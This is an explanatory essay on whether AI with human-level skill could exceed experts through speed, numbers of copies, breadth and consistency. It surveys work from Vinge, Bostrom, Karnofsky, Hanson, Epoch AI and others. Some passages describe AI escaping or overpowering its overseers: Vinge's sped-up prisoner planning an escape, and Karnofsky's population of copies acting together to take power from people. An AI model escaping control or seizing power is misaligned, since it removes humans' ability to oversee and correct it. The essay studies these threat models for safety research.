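# Superhuman speed, breadth and consistency in AI systems with human-level skill

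## Two ways to exceed a human expert

An AI system can outdo a human expert in the quantity of its work or in the quality. Suppose a system drafts commercial contracts exactly as well as a good lawyer. It finishes each one in two minutes, can draft ten thousand at once for any jurisdiction, and is equally careful at any hour. A second lawyer who compared one of its contracts with one of the good lawyer's would have no reason to prefer either, but a company that compared how much each could deliver in a week would easily choose the system.

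Per-task skill is the quality of a system's result on a single task, regardless of how much time or how many workers it took. The contract system and the lawyer have equal per-task skill, but the system has a quantitative advantage: it does human-quality work faster, in more copies, across more fields and more consistently than a person can. These advantages don't always occur together. A firm could get copies without speed by hiring ten thousand lawyers, and a very slow program could still be perfectly consistent, giving the same quality of answer to the same kind of case every time. A qualitative advantage would be the ability to produce results that no person could produce even with ample time. A system that drafted like the best lawyer alive would not have one, because that lawyer could match it.

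Breadth is a little harder to classify, because it can look like greater skill on a single task. A system with ordinary competence in German employment law, Brazilian tax and Delaware company law will probably draft a licence agreement involving all three better than a lawyer who knows only one. The advantage still counts as quantitative, because the lawyer could catch up given a few months and a library.

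### Where the distinction comes from

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished fast minds from better ones while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One minute of the masters' time would then give the prisoner nearly two years to plan an escape. Vinge called this "fast thinking" kind of superintelligence weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would take more than running a mind like ours faster, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like, and offered only the image of a dog's mind running very fast. He noted that many speculations about superintelligence seemed to assume the weak kind, but he thought the strong kind was a better guide to what was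 coming.

Four years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it were simply sped up enough. Anders Sandberg (1997) replied on 6 October, in *Re: Genius dogs*, by distinguishing qualitative intelligence, which is how good a mind's solutions are, from quantitative intelligence, which is how many problems it gets through in a given time. Speeding up a mind adds only to the quantitative kind. Sandberg's distinction is easier to test than Vinge's because it sorts what minds produce rather than the minds themselves. By August 1998 the list's *FAQ* had an entry on "weak" and "strong" superintelligence. It described the weak kind as a human-like brain on faster hardware, which at a thousand times the biological speed could think a thousand times more thoughts in a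 given time. It described the strong kind more cautiously, attributing to "some people" the idea that no human brain could match it at any speed.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms of superintelligence, where Vinge had two. The EA Forum's online reference work defines each in its own entry. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (*Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform every existing cognitive system across a wide range of general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent (*Quality superintelligence*). *Superintelligence 5*, notes for a reading group on the book, compares the three forms to a baker who improves by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or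 baking better cakes.

The contract system works faster than a human expert and produces more. It is not yet a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because a large enough legal profession could also produce ten thousand separate contracts. To become one, the system's copies would have to combine their work. Bostrom's scheme has no separate form of superintelligence for breadth or consistency. He instead lists reliability among the advantages of digital hardware, along with components that run millions of times faster than neurons, and ease of copying among the advantages of software.

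Bostrom also distinguished direct from indirect reach. The three forms are good at different tasks at first, so their direct reach differs, but each could eventually create the others, so their indirect reach is the same. If Bostrom is right, a quantitative advantage can slowly lead to a qualitative one, and the important question is how long that would take.

### As good as which lawyer?

The imaginary contract system was assumed to be "as good as a good lawyer", but that phrase can hide a large difference in speed. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reported on a comparison by the research group LegalBenchmarks.ai, which gave 30 real drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. The lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time, and the AI tools averaged 57%.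 The best lawyer reached 70% and the best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3%, a difference of one draft if each completed all 30 tasks. The lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task, while the tools took seconds.

The tools and the lawyers also made different errors. When a task called for a 10% penalty clause, every tool reproduced the figure, but one lawyer wrote 9%. When a task required the parties' details from a screenshot, along with templates, term sheets and emails, only the human lawyer got complete details. Whether these tools were at human level depends on whether they are compared with the average lawyer, the best lawyer, or whichever lawyer is best at each task.

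The economist Tom Cunningham made these comparisons exact in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023), which distinguishes four grades of "superhuman". Let $a$ be the correct answer to a question, $\bar a$ the machine's answer, $\hat a_i$ the answer of person $i$ out of $m$ people, and $E$ the average over all questions. The machine's error is then $E[(a-\bar a)^2]$, and each grade sets a different upper limit on this error.

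| Grade | The bar | As a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average person's error | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Medium | The error of everyone's averaged answer | $E[(a-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Strong | The error of the best single person | $\min_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |
| Super-strong | The error of whoever is best on each question | $E[\min_i (a-\hat a_i)^2]$ |

A strongly superhuman machine has to beat one human champion who answers every question. To be super-strongly superhuman, it has to beat a team that assigns each question to a specialist, such as a tax lawyer for tax questions.

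The medium and strong grades have no fixed order, as Cunningham points out. Say that a claim is worth $100,000. If one lawyer estimates $90,000 and another $110,000, their average is exactly right and beats both of them. If one says $100,000 and the other $120,000, the average is $10,000 out and the better lawyer is exactly right. (Nobody can average two contracts, so the medium grade applies only where answers are numbers or votes. The other three carry over to drafting well enough.)

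Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* describes a study in which 16 law professors wrote 40 questions that contract law students might ask, answered them, and then judged answers blind in nearly 3,000 comparisons. The AI answers won 75% of their match-ups with professors' answers, but the AI systems performed only about as well as the best instructor in the group. In Cunningham's terms, they were well past the weak grade but only level with the bar for the strong one.

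None of the grades quite amounts to a qualitative advantage. Even the super-strong grade compares the machine only with the answers people actually gave, and a person with another month might have given a better answer.

### What the speed is worth

Per-task skill also limits how much of the speed people can use. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured quality and speed separately on tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers. On 220 tasks, experts ranked the work of AI models against that of professionals without being told which was which. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, produced the better work 39% of the time. Professionals took 404 minutes per task on average, while GPT-5 was 90 times faster, at about four and a half minutes.

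Somebody has to read the draft, though, and that took an expert 109 minutes on average. If the draft is not good enough, the expert then does the whole job anyway. With $M$ for the model's time, $R$ for review, $H$ for the human's own working time and $w$ for the model's win rate, the expected time is

$$M + R + (1-w)H = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes.}$$

The factor has fallen from 90 to 1.12. It rises to 1.39 if the expert can ask for as many new drafts as needed.

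By the same formula, a model that won every comparison would still be only about 3.6 times as fast as the professional if an expert spent 109 minutes checking each piece of work. So the system with ten thousand contracts changes very little for a client who has a lawyer read every draft, and a great deal for a client who signs them unread or leaves the checking to another machine. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the time people spend reviewing one another's work, which makes the humans look better, and the cost of rare catastrophic mistakes, which makes the models look better.

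### Learning from people and learning from results

How good a system becomes at a single task depends partly on how its developers train it. Imitation learning trains a system to predict or reproduce what human demonstrators do. For the contract system, this would mean showing it many contracts written by lawyers and adjusting it until each sentence it writes is one a lawyer would probably have written next. Developers often use this method without calling it imitation learning. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), noted in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that object recognition systems copy the people who label pictures, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers.

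Outcome training scores the results of what a system does and makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, define as learning to achieve a goal by trial and error. The score might depend on who wins a game, whether a proof-checking program accepts a proof or, for contracts, whether a clause holds up in court.

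The imitation ceiling is the idea that a system trained only to imitate people cannot exceed their per-task skill. It seems plausible because imitation training counts any departure from the demonstrators as an error, even an improvement. If lawyers habitually leave a certain loophole open, a system that closes it scores lower than one that leaves it open.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warned that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on the systems that learn from it. They compared two neural networks with the same architecture. One learned to predict the moves in a collection of expert games. The other, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned by playing against itself, scored by who won each game. The first network became better at predicting what human professionals would play, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it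 within a day of starting to train. But contract law has no measure of success as clear as the undisputed winner of a Go game.

Silver and Sutton argue that imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics, because new theorems and technologies are not in the human record. They give the same warning about systems that learn from human ratings, since a rater who fails to appreciate a better strategy will not reward it. Theirs is a position paper, and its best examples come from games and formal mathematics, where scoring is easiest. Cunningham doubts that imitation has this limit and lists five mechanisms by which an imitator could beat the people it copies, including averaging out their random mistakes and combining the knowledge of specialists.

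### Why anyone would want an imitator

The attraction of imitation is safety. Christiano's Arbital essay *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* describes a method in which an expert defines a goal by demonstrating how to achieve it and an AI system imitates the demonstration. The system may fail to do what the expert wanted, but it is unlikely to pursue a goal hostile to the expert. In the cautious version Christiano had in mind, the system can perform a task only if a human can already perform it in substantially the same way.

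Christiano then observed that for most approaches to AI control, the difficulty is keeping a system's behaviour as intended while its capabilities grow, whereas for apprenticeship learning it is getting the best possible performance. In his 2016 note, he wrote that the trouble with scaling up imitation is that it may stop working and be replaced or supplemented by something else, not that it will become dangerous. This performance problem is indirectly a safety problem, because if imitators fall too far behind, developers will turn to methods that are harder to keep safe.

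Christiano hoped the problem could be solved by what the Arbital essay calls bootstrapping. The system would imitate a person who can call on AI assistants. Those assistants could learn in the same way, and as they improved, so would the performance being imitated. At the time, this was a research proposal that no one had demonstrated.

Pure imitators are rare among today's leading systems. Language models begin by predicting human text. Developers then train them on answers by paid writers, which Cunningham still counts as imitation, and on people's ratings of the models' own answers. He does not count the ratings as imitation, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. The first AlphaGo, which predates today's chatbots, also mixed methods, learning from expert games and then from playing itself. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program for formal mathematics,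 started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and, as Silver and Sutton recount, generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. The legal and occupational scores above therefore reflect a mixture of methods and do not show how much imitation alone would have achieved.

The strategic question is what would happen if people could trust only AI systems whose skill at each task stopped at the level of their human demonstrators. Speed, copies, breadth and consistency might make up for the missing skill, or such systems might lose out to systems that others had trained on results. One position is that many fast copies of a skilled person are enough, because most of what people want from superhuman AI is a lot of good human work. Another is that quantity cannot replace quality, because minds that lack the right idea cannot solve some problems, however many hours they work.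 A third is that the premise is wrong, because a model of many people is not limited to the skill of any one of them, so the limit on its skill is higher than it looks or does not exist.

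## The case that many fast copies are enough

In 2019 Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, asked whether programs that imitate people could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. The imitations would be no cleverer than the people they copied, but Cohen was hopeful because they could think much faster than a person and there could be a great many of them. They might bring about worldwide coordination on AI, or act as a police force that finds dangerous projects early.

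The training would start with a group of people in a house with a computer. Researchers would show them pictures, videos and sound files and record what they typed in response. A learning program would then search for the policy that best explained the record. A policy is a rule that turns what someone has seen so far into what they do next. Once the researchers were satisfied with the policy, they would freeze it, which would make it quick to run because the program would no longer have to track rival explanations. Cohen described this process for a computer with unlimited power, so a real version would need approximations. Even if it worked, somebody would still have to convince every serious AI lab to use imitations instead of superhuman systems.

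Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, later suggested that if developers could find a learning program that matched one particular adult, including how that person keeps learning, the job would seem nearly finished. They could then run a million copies of that person at 100 times human speed and have them work together on making AI safe.

A million copies at 100 times human speed would do 100 million researcher-years of work every calendar year. The leading AI labs together employ roughly 10,000 people, according to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), and not all of them do research. Those 10,000 people would need 10,000 years to put in the same hours.

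In a comment on *Alignment proposal*, a plan for raising an imitator's abilities over repeated rounds of training, Byrnes wrote that he thought a million fast copies looked simpler and at least as promising. The proposal's author answered that a copy running at 100 times human speed for a decade would have to imitate a person for 1,000 years, which may be hard to do faithfully. Nobody has lived that long, so it isn't clear what a correct imitation would do. Developers could avoid the problem by giving the copies many short tasks in parallel, but the author expected the result to be much less capable than AI built in easier ways.

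Byrnes himself doubts that anyone can meet the condition by imitation. His 2026 post, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, concerns the ability to keep learning over months and years. A researcher who spends a year on a problem comes to think about it differently. Byrnes argues that how a person does this is far outside what a language model trained on human output can represent, however much text the model can take in at once. Developers could add a loop that keeps retraining the model on new data, but the learning would then come from the loop, not the imitation. So the million-copies argument is about what a faithful imitation would be worth, and offers little evidence on whether developers can make one.

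### A population the size of a country

Holden Karnofsky used the same advantages to support a warning. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that AI could overpower humanity without being any smarter than people. He assumed only that an AI system could do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and asked how many such systems there would be. Earlier writers had mostly imagined a superintelligence with extraordinary powers of invention and persuasion.

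His answer depends on the gap between the cost of training a system and the cost of running it. Both are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take $10^{30}$ FLOP and that running one copy at human speed would take $10^{14}$ FLOP per second. A year has about $3.2 \times 10^{7}$ seconds, so the computing power that went into training could instead supply

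$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.2 \times 10^{7}} \approx 3 \times 10^{8} \text{ copy-years,}$$

or about 300 million copies running for a year each. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. Karnofsky put the world's working-age population at 65% of 7.9 billion, or roughly 5 billion, so the copies would come to about 6% of it.

Training takes so much more computation than running because a model has to process an enormous amount of text while it learns. The language model GPT-3 took about $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, according to *Counting AGIs* (2024), a survey of estimates like Karnofsky's. It needs $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP to produce one token, a piece of text averaging three quarters of a word. OpenAI could have used the training computation to generate about 900 billion tokens with GPT-3.

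The gap tends to widen as models grow. Tom Davidson, a forecaster whose work *Counting AGIs* covers, calculated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each producing ten tokens a second. He assumed that each new generation would have ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learn from ten times as much data. Training would take a hundred times as much computation, but running each copy would take only ten times as much, so each generation's training hardware could run ten times as many copies as the last. That gives 3 million copies for the next generation and 30 million for the one after.

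### Where the numbers came from

Karnofsky based his two inputs on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing a transformative AI would need by comparing it with biological quantities such as the computing done by a human brain. He chose values that describe a world in which human-level AI arrives fairly early, rather than the report's central figures. His figure for the computing needed to run the AI is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. His figure for training it is about ten times the computing the report expected to be available in 2036, and is near the 30th percentile of one of the report's more optimistic estimates of what training would require. He also treated the report as if it described one system trained in one enormous run, although Cotra meant it as a way of setting bounds.

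The number of copies depends heavily on how much compute each one needs to run. If Karnofsky had used the central estimate of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second and changed nothing else, he would have got 30 million copies. But Davidson's work implies a median of about $10^{35}$ FLOP for training, which exceeds Karnofsky's training figure by a much larger factor. Using both central estimates gives about 3 trillion copy-years. Karnofsky is therefore right that the central estimates would strengthen his point, though a training run of that size would also come much later.

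Karnofsky's count is low in one respect, because the training hardware can keep running copies after it has done one training run's worth of computation. *Counting AGIs* gives 100 days as a common length for a training run. Hardware that can do $10^{30}$ FLOP in 100 days can run about 1.2 billion of his copies at once, for as long as the hardware lasts.

Karnofsky also treated the first population of copies as a starting point. Copies that do skilled work can earn money, which they or their owners can use to rent more hardware. Copies that do research can find ways to run more copies on the same hardware. He thought that if a group with human skills, and numbers close to humanity's, set out to take power from people, it would be a problem for all of civilisation. He compared it to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring civilisation down using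 only the internet. The argument depends on the copies acting together, and he left the question of why they would want to take power for later.

### How many workers could the hardware run today?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing and AI, tried to work out how many workers OpenAI's hardware could have supplied in October 2025. It estimated that the company's chips for running models could do about $10^{25}$ FLOP a day, and that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. It was harder to decide how much of this equals one person's work.

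| What counts as one worker | Workers on OpenAI's hardware |
|---|---|
| A human brain, at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second | About 0.1 million |
| Karnofsky's copy, at $10^{14}$ FLOP per second | About 1.2 million |
| The 0.8 to 8 million tokens GPT-5 uses on tasks that fill a person's eight-hour day | 2.4 to 24 million |
| The 240,000 tokens' worth of thinking a person does in eight hours | About 80 million |

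The second row applies Karnofsky's running cost to Epoch AI's estimate of the hardware. The third uses software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Epoch AI combined the last two methods and got a median of 7 million workers, compared with 2.1 million at the world's largest employer. The 90% interval runs from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The highest figure in the table is about 700 times the lowest, although the hardware is the same throughout. The gap between the last two rows shows that the same chips can run fewer copies of a system if it has to reason at great length to reach human quality. GPT-5 needed between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as a person's thinking would suggest for the same hours of work. *Counting AGIs* also considers systems that need a thousand or even ten thousand times as many tokens as a person, which would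 reduce the number of copies in proportion.

Karnofsky's 2022 assumption about the computing power needed to run one AI worker holds up fairly well, since it gives a number about a sixth of Epoch AI's median. The big difference is in the total hardware, because a developer that could complete his training run in 100 days would have about a thousand times the computing power OpenAI used to run models in 2025.

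The industry is adding hardware quickly, though. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run on all the AI hardware produced worldwide from 2025 through 2027. An agent here means one continuous session of a model like those that now write software on their own. Li and Bye used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits AI chip production, to calculate how many chips could be made, then multiplied by the number of agents one chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models.

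An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, so Li and Bye equate this population with about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. DeepSeek V4 Pro needs less hardware per agent, so the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, working as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

The estimate for the most capable models is between a tenth and a little over half of Karnofsky's 300 million, and that population would be reached nearly ten years before his date of 2036. But Karnofsky assigned his whole population to one developer, while these chips will belong to many. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. The new figures also count hours rather than finished work, and a session that runs all night may produce nothing useful.

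For someone who expects AI skill to stop at the human level, the trend matters more than any of these totals. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI also found that the price of a fixed level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Developers usually spend part of such savings on better models. If imitation can't take AI past the human level, they could spend all the savings on more copies.

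### Hanson's economy of copied people

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has given the fullest account of what a world of copied minds might be like. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) supposed that engineers can scan a human brain and run a model of it, with the same connections, on a fast computer. The result is an emulation, or "em", with the habits, memories and skills of the person scanned. Hanson assumed that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond a few small adjustments. In an earlier talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) also said that nobody can merge two ems or take out the part that is good at music. His scenario is a good test of what quantity can do because it almost entirely rules out better minds.

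The main consequence is very fast growth. As Hanson explained in the talk, factories can make machines quickly but nobody can make people quickly, and giving a worker 1,000 machines instead of 500 doesn't help much. If factories can also make substitutes for workers, the supply of workers no longer limits growth. An economy that now doubles about every 15 years could double every month or faster.

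Training gets cheaper for the same reason. An employer can train one em and then make as many copies as needed. In Hanson's example, a plumber starts each day by splitting into a thousand copies. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor has the rest of the day off and remembers an easy life, although the copies have spent nearly all their combined time working. In the book, Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work. They cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever they learn on the job is lost.

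Speed matters less than one might expect, because the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. One em at a thousand times human speed costs about as much as a thousand ems at normal speed. Hanson calls it a "myth" that fast minds would greatly increase growth, and thinks speed is useful mainly for coordination. In a talk, he describes a firm of 341 people in which every boss has four subordinates. One em running 21 times faster replaces the top 21 bosses, who would otherwise need meetings to find out what the others think. A software developer could similarly outline a large program, split into copies that each write one part, and then keep a single copy to test the whole.

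In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans, because employers would have no reason to copy anyone else. In the book, he describes them as about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. This strengthens the case for quantity, because a developer who can copy one person a million times can pick the best person available for each job. A population at "human level" would therefore be far more skilled than the human population.

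But Hanson is mostly concerned with output, and shows how an economy could grow very large by adding workers. He expects innovation to matter less to ems than it does to people now, because more of their growth would come from increasing inputs. Cohen and Byrnes want their copies to solve a research problem that people have not yet solved, and progress on it may depend less on the number of workers. Hanson also takes for granted that the copies are faithful, because an em copies the brain's own wiring. Byrnes doubts this of imitators, which have only the person's behaviour to learn from.

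### Amodei's country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a better-known description of a population of AI workers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he repeats a definition of powerful AI that he first published in 2024. Under that definition, the hardware used to train the model could run millions of instances of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances could work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how a national security adviser should react if 50 million geniuses suddenly appeared somewhere in the world.

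This is very close to Karnofsky's and Byrnes's pictures in numbers and speed, but Amodei's definition begins with skill. The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and does its tasks better than the most capable humans. That makes it hard to tell how much of the country's power comes from the number of its citizens, 50 million, and how much from their genius. The same difficulty applies to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power.

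Amodei's essay only partly supports the case for quantity, because the many fast workers it imagines are also geniuses. If they were ordinary professionals instead, fifty million of them working at ten times human speed would still do as much as 500 million people, or a tenth of the world's working-age population, and they would also work all night. Their numbers alone would give a security adviser plenty to worry about. But they might not bring the rapid scientific discovery Amodei hopes for, because his essay relies on minds better than any scientist's to prove unsolved theorems.

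### What has to be true

The case depends first on whether the work of many copies adds up, and how much they must cooperate for that to happen depends on the job. Ten thousand contracts or a thousand plumbing jobs require no cooperation. The population that worries Karnofsky has to pool its money and act together, but its members can earn that money separately, through ordinary work. Byrnes's million researchers would have to divide one problem among themselves and combine their results, and Epoch AI reports that this could limit progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

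Faster thinking also may not speed up progress much. If a researcher spends most of the year waiting for results, thinking 100 times faster saves little of that year. Amodei notes that the physical world, or the software a model works with, may limit how fast it can go. Multiplying copies by speed, as in the figure of 100 million researcher-years, gives the most work the copies could do if they never had to wait. It also assumes that a century of one person's thought is worth as much as a year of thought from each of a hundred people, which may overstate or understate the value of speed, depending on the problem.

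The quality of the work also has to hold up over long runs. Even in Hanson's scenario, where the copies are exact, minds grow inflexible with experience. In the MIT IDE interview, he gave an em a useful career of perhaps a century of its own time, which is about five weeks of calendar time at the typical speed of 1,000 times human. Employers would then have to start again with a younger copy, keeping only what the old one had written down or taught to others. Imitators may need replacing much sooner, because their training records cover human behavior over hours or weeks, not centuries. Cohen's frozen policy could be restarted from the same point whenever it went wrong, but each restart would discard what that copy had worked out. A policy that went on learning would keep its discoveries, but the longer it ran, the harder it would be to tell whether it still thought like the person it had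 copied.

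## The case that quantity cannot replace quality of thought

Vinge asked whether a thousand years of life would give a dog's mind, running at very high speed, any human insight. He clearly expected that it would not. At the million-fold speed-up he imagined for a prisoner, the thousand years would take about nine hours. He suspected that speed has similar limits for people. He wrote that after a few thousand years, a mind whose capacity never grows would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person, and at a million times normal speed those years would pass in a day or two.

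People who hold this position argue that each mind has a limit on the ideas it can grasp or invent, and that extra hours and copies only produce more work below that limit. They can still accept that fast copies would get through all the world's contracts.

The dog example supports only part of this claim. It suggests that a mind can have such a limit, but not that people have one that would stop them from solving the problems they care about. People can write things down, build on what others wrote, and invent notation for thoughts that are too big to hold at once. Perhaps any mind that can do these things is limited only by time.

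### Twenty poodles and a genius

Sandberg distinguished qualitative from quantitative intelligence in response to *Genius dogs*, a message in which Bostrom (1997) argued that a sped-up human brain could be a superintelligence, and that a sped-up dog's brain could too. Bostrom relied on the universal Turing machine, a very simple device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, and can carry out any computation given the right program. A person of normal intelligence with enough scrap paper, time and patience can do the same. So a person could compute whatever a superintelligence computes by following its program, and a fast enough person could do it just as quickly.

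For the dogs, Bostrom gave a recipe. Take twenty poodles and spend a few months teaching them the machine's basic operations, with coloured lights as the input and a push of the paw as the output. Upload their brains to an enormous computer and let them run up and down a virtual tape that holds the program of a genius. Poodles get bored and make mistakes, so the kennel's output is whatever most of the dogs did, and any dog that disagreed gets a virtual electric shock. The vote would work rather well. If each dog slipped on one step in twenty, independently of the others, at least half of them would slip together only about once in 90 million steps. (At Karnofsky's $10^{14}$ operations per second, that is still about a million errors in every simulated second, so Bostrom would have needed more poodles.)

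Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, had argued in a debate the year before that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, no matter how long or hard they thought. The poodle example didn't change his mind. He replied that anyone who has a superintelligent program already has a superintelligence, and would do better to run it on an ordinary computer. He thought the interesting question was how hard the program would be to create. He also argued that the dogs wouldn't be superintelligent, because the intelligence would belong to whatever they were simulating. He wanted to know what would happen if a genie sped up someone's thinking a million-fold and that person had only their own reasoning to rely on.

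That evening Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded an AI safety institute, wrote that a sped-up brain is a superintelligence if "intelligence" means computing power, but not if it means smartness. He had defined smartness on the list the previous December as what a mind sees as obvious, what it can see as obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. He compared the gap between inventing and comprehending to the gap in computer science between P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Many physics students can follow the derivation of general relativity, but very few of them would have found it.

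On this account, a smarter mind can grasp more at once. Yudkowsky imagined one that could take in all of human knowledge at a glance, as people take in a picture. Thinking faster would not increase how much a person can grasp at once.

The next day Bostrom conceded that only the whole kennel would be superintelligent. But he still gave a qualified yes to the question about the genie. The person would need enough motivation, and someone would first have to teach them a "universal intelligence algorithm", a general method for producing intelligence, such as simulating evolution. He guessed that such a method might fit on the back of an envelope, and that a smart person might discover it in a few months or even an afternoon. He thought nobody had done so because the method would be far too inefficient to be useful.

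Finney doubted this. A year earlier he had asked the list to imagine an infinitely fast computer and explain how they would program it to be intelligent. The few who answered thought it might take days, but Finney didn't know where he would start. He considered running Tierra, a program in which pieces of code compete and reproduce, until something clever evolved. The likely result was a huge tangle of code that would take years to study and might contain intelligent beings its owner could not recognise. Bostrom had run into the same problem. A brute-force search needs an automatic test of success, because nobody could inspect all the candidates by hand. If the test were a fixed set of IQ questions, the search would find programs that could answer only those questions.

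Later events partly support Bostrom. Developers train today's language models with backpropagation, one of the learning rules he suggested, and it does fit on an envelope. But getting from the rule to the models took decades and an enormous amount of human writing. The writing also made an automatic test possible, which Bostrom lacked, because a program can score a model on how well it predicts the next word. This score measures how well the model imitates human writing, rather than the intelligence Bostrom needed to test.

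### A person with enough paper

Bostrom's point about Turing machines is the most direct objection to the idea that some minds are qualitatively better. If a person can carry out any computation, then a person with enough time could produce anything a computer can, and every qualitative advantage would be a difference in speed.

One reply is that carrying out a program is different from understanding it or having found it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks no Chinese but gives sensible answers to questions he can't read by following written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. Searle used the case to argue that computers don't understand anything. Finney, Yudkowsky and Sandberg instead concluded from cases like it that any intelligence belongs to the whole system, not to whoever carries out the steps. The man has no say in what the program does, and he couldn't write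 another rule book if someone took his away. Similarly, a monkey with a universal computer might know that it wanted bananas, but it wouldn't know what to program.

The other reply is about time. Suppose a person does one arithmetic step per second and never sleeps. At $10^{15}$ steps for each second of brain activity, simulating one second of somebody's thinking would take

$$\frac{10^{15}\ \text{seconds}}{3.2 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds per year}} \approx 32 \text{ million years.}$$

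A person sped up a million-fold would need 32 years to simulate one second of thought, and about a billion years to simulate a year of it. Byrnes's million copies, running at 100 times human speed, could together do $10^8$ steps per second if they divided the work perfectly. They would need nearly four months to simulate one second of one mind, and the chips they ran on could have run the program directly. Yudkowsky had guessed that people could simulate the minds he imagined only through "billions of years of labor", and for that reason called the equivalence of all computers practically irrelevant.

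The objection is right in principle but doesn't help anyone planning a workforce. It also shows that the phrase "no person could produce it even with ample time" has to exclude people who blindly follow somebody else's program. The boundary of this exclusion is unclear, since children do long division without knowing why it works. The exclusion also shouldn't cover a population of ordinary researchers who discover a better way of thinking for themselves and then use it. In that case quantity would have turned into quality, and whether this can happen depends on how hard such discoveries are for ordinary minds.

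### Building a strong reasoner from weaker ones

In Christiano's bootstrapping plan, which he later called capability amplification, copies of a weak AI system work together on a question that is too hard for any one of them, and developers train a new system to imitate the whole group. Copies of the new system then form the next group, and the process repeats. The plan works only if each group is more capable than its individual members and the training preserves most of the gain.

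In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) doubted that groups of copies would be better in the way that matters. MIRI, which he co-founded, published the memo with Christiano's replies. In the version of the plan Yudkowsky had heard, each copy works for at most a day, because researchers could never collect enough examples of people working for a month. He imagined a copy that starts out knowing arithmetic and is bright enough to learn algebra by evening, and asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimization.

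Hessian-free optimization is a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives, which measure how a slope changes, without writing out the huge table of them. Yudkowsky chose it, though it was already out of date, because it has no everyday picture that would let someone without calculus use it in an engineering design, and he thought such a person would be very unlikely to invent one. He could see the copies succeeding only by acting like an immortal dog that had learned to operate a Turing machine. Christiano replied that the way to settle the question was to run the experiment. He couldn't test this exact example, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. But he thought his approach could do things that he considered even harder, and he asked Yudkowsky to be more precise about what would fail.

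Yudkowsky also understood the copies to be less intelligent than an average person. He wasn't sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent fire or the wheel. Christiano saw this as a disagreement about how far people can break thinking into pieces, and hoped to find simple tasks on which their predictions would differ.

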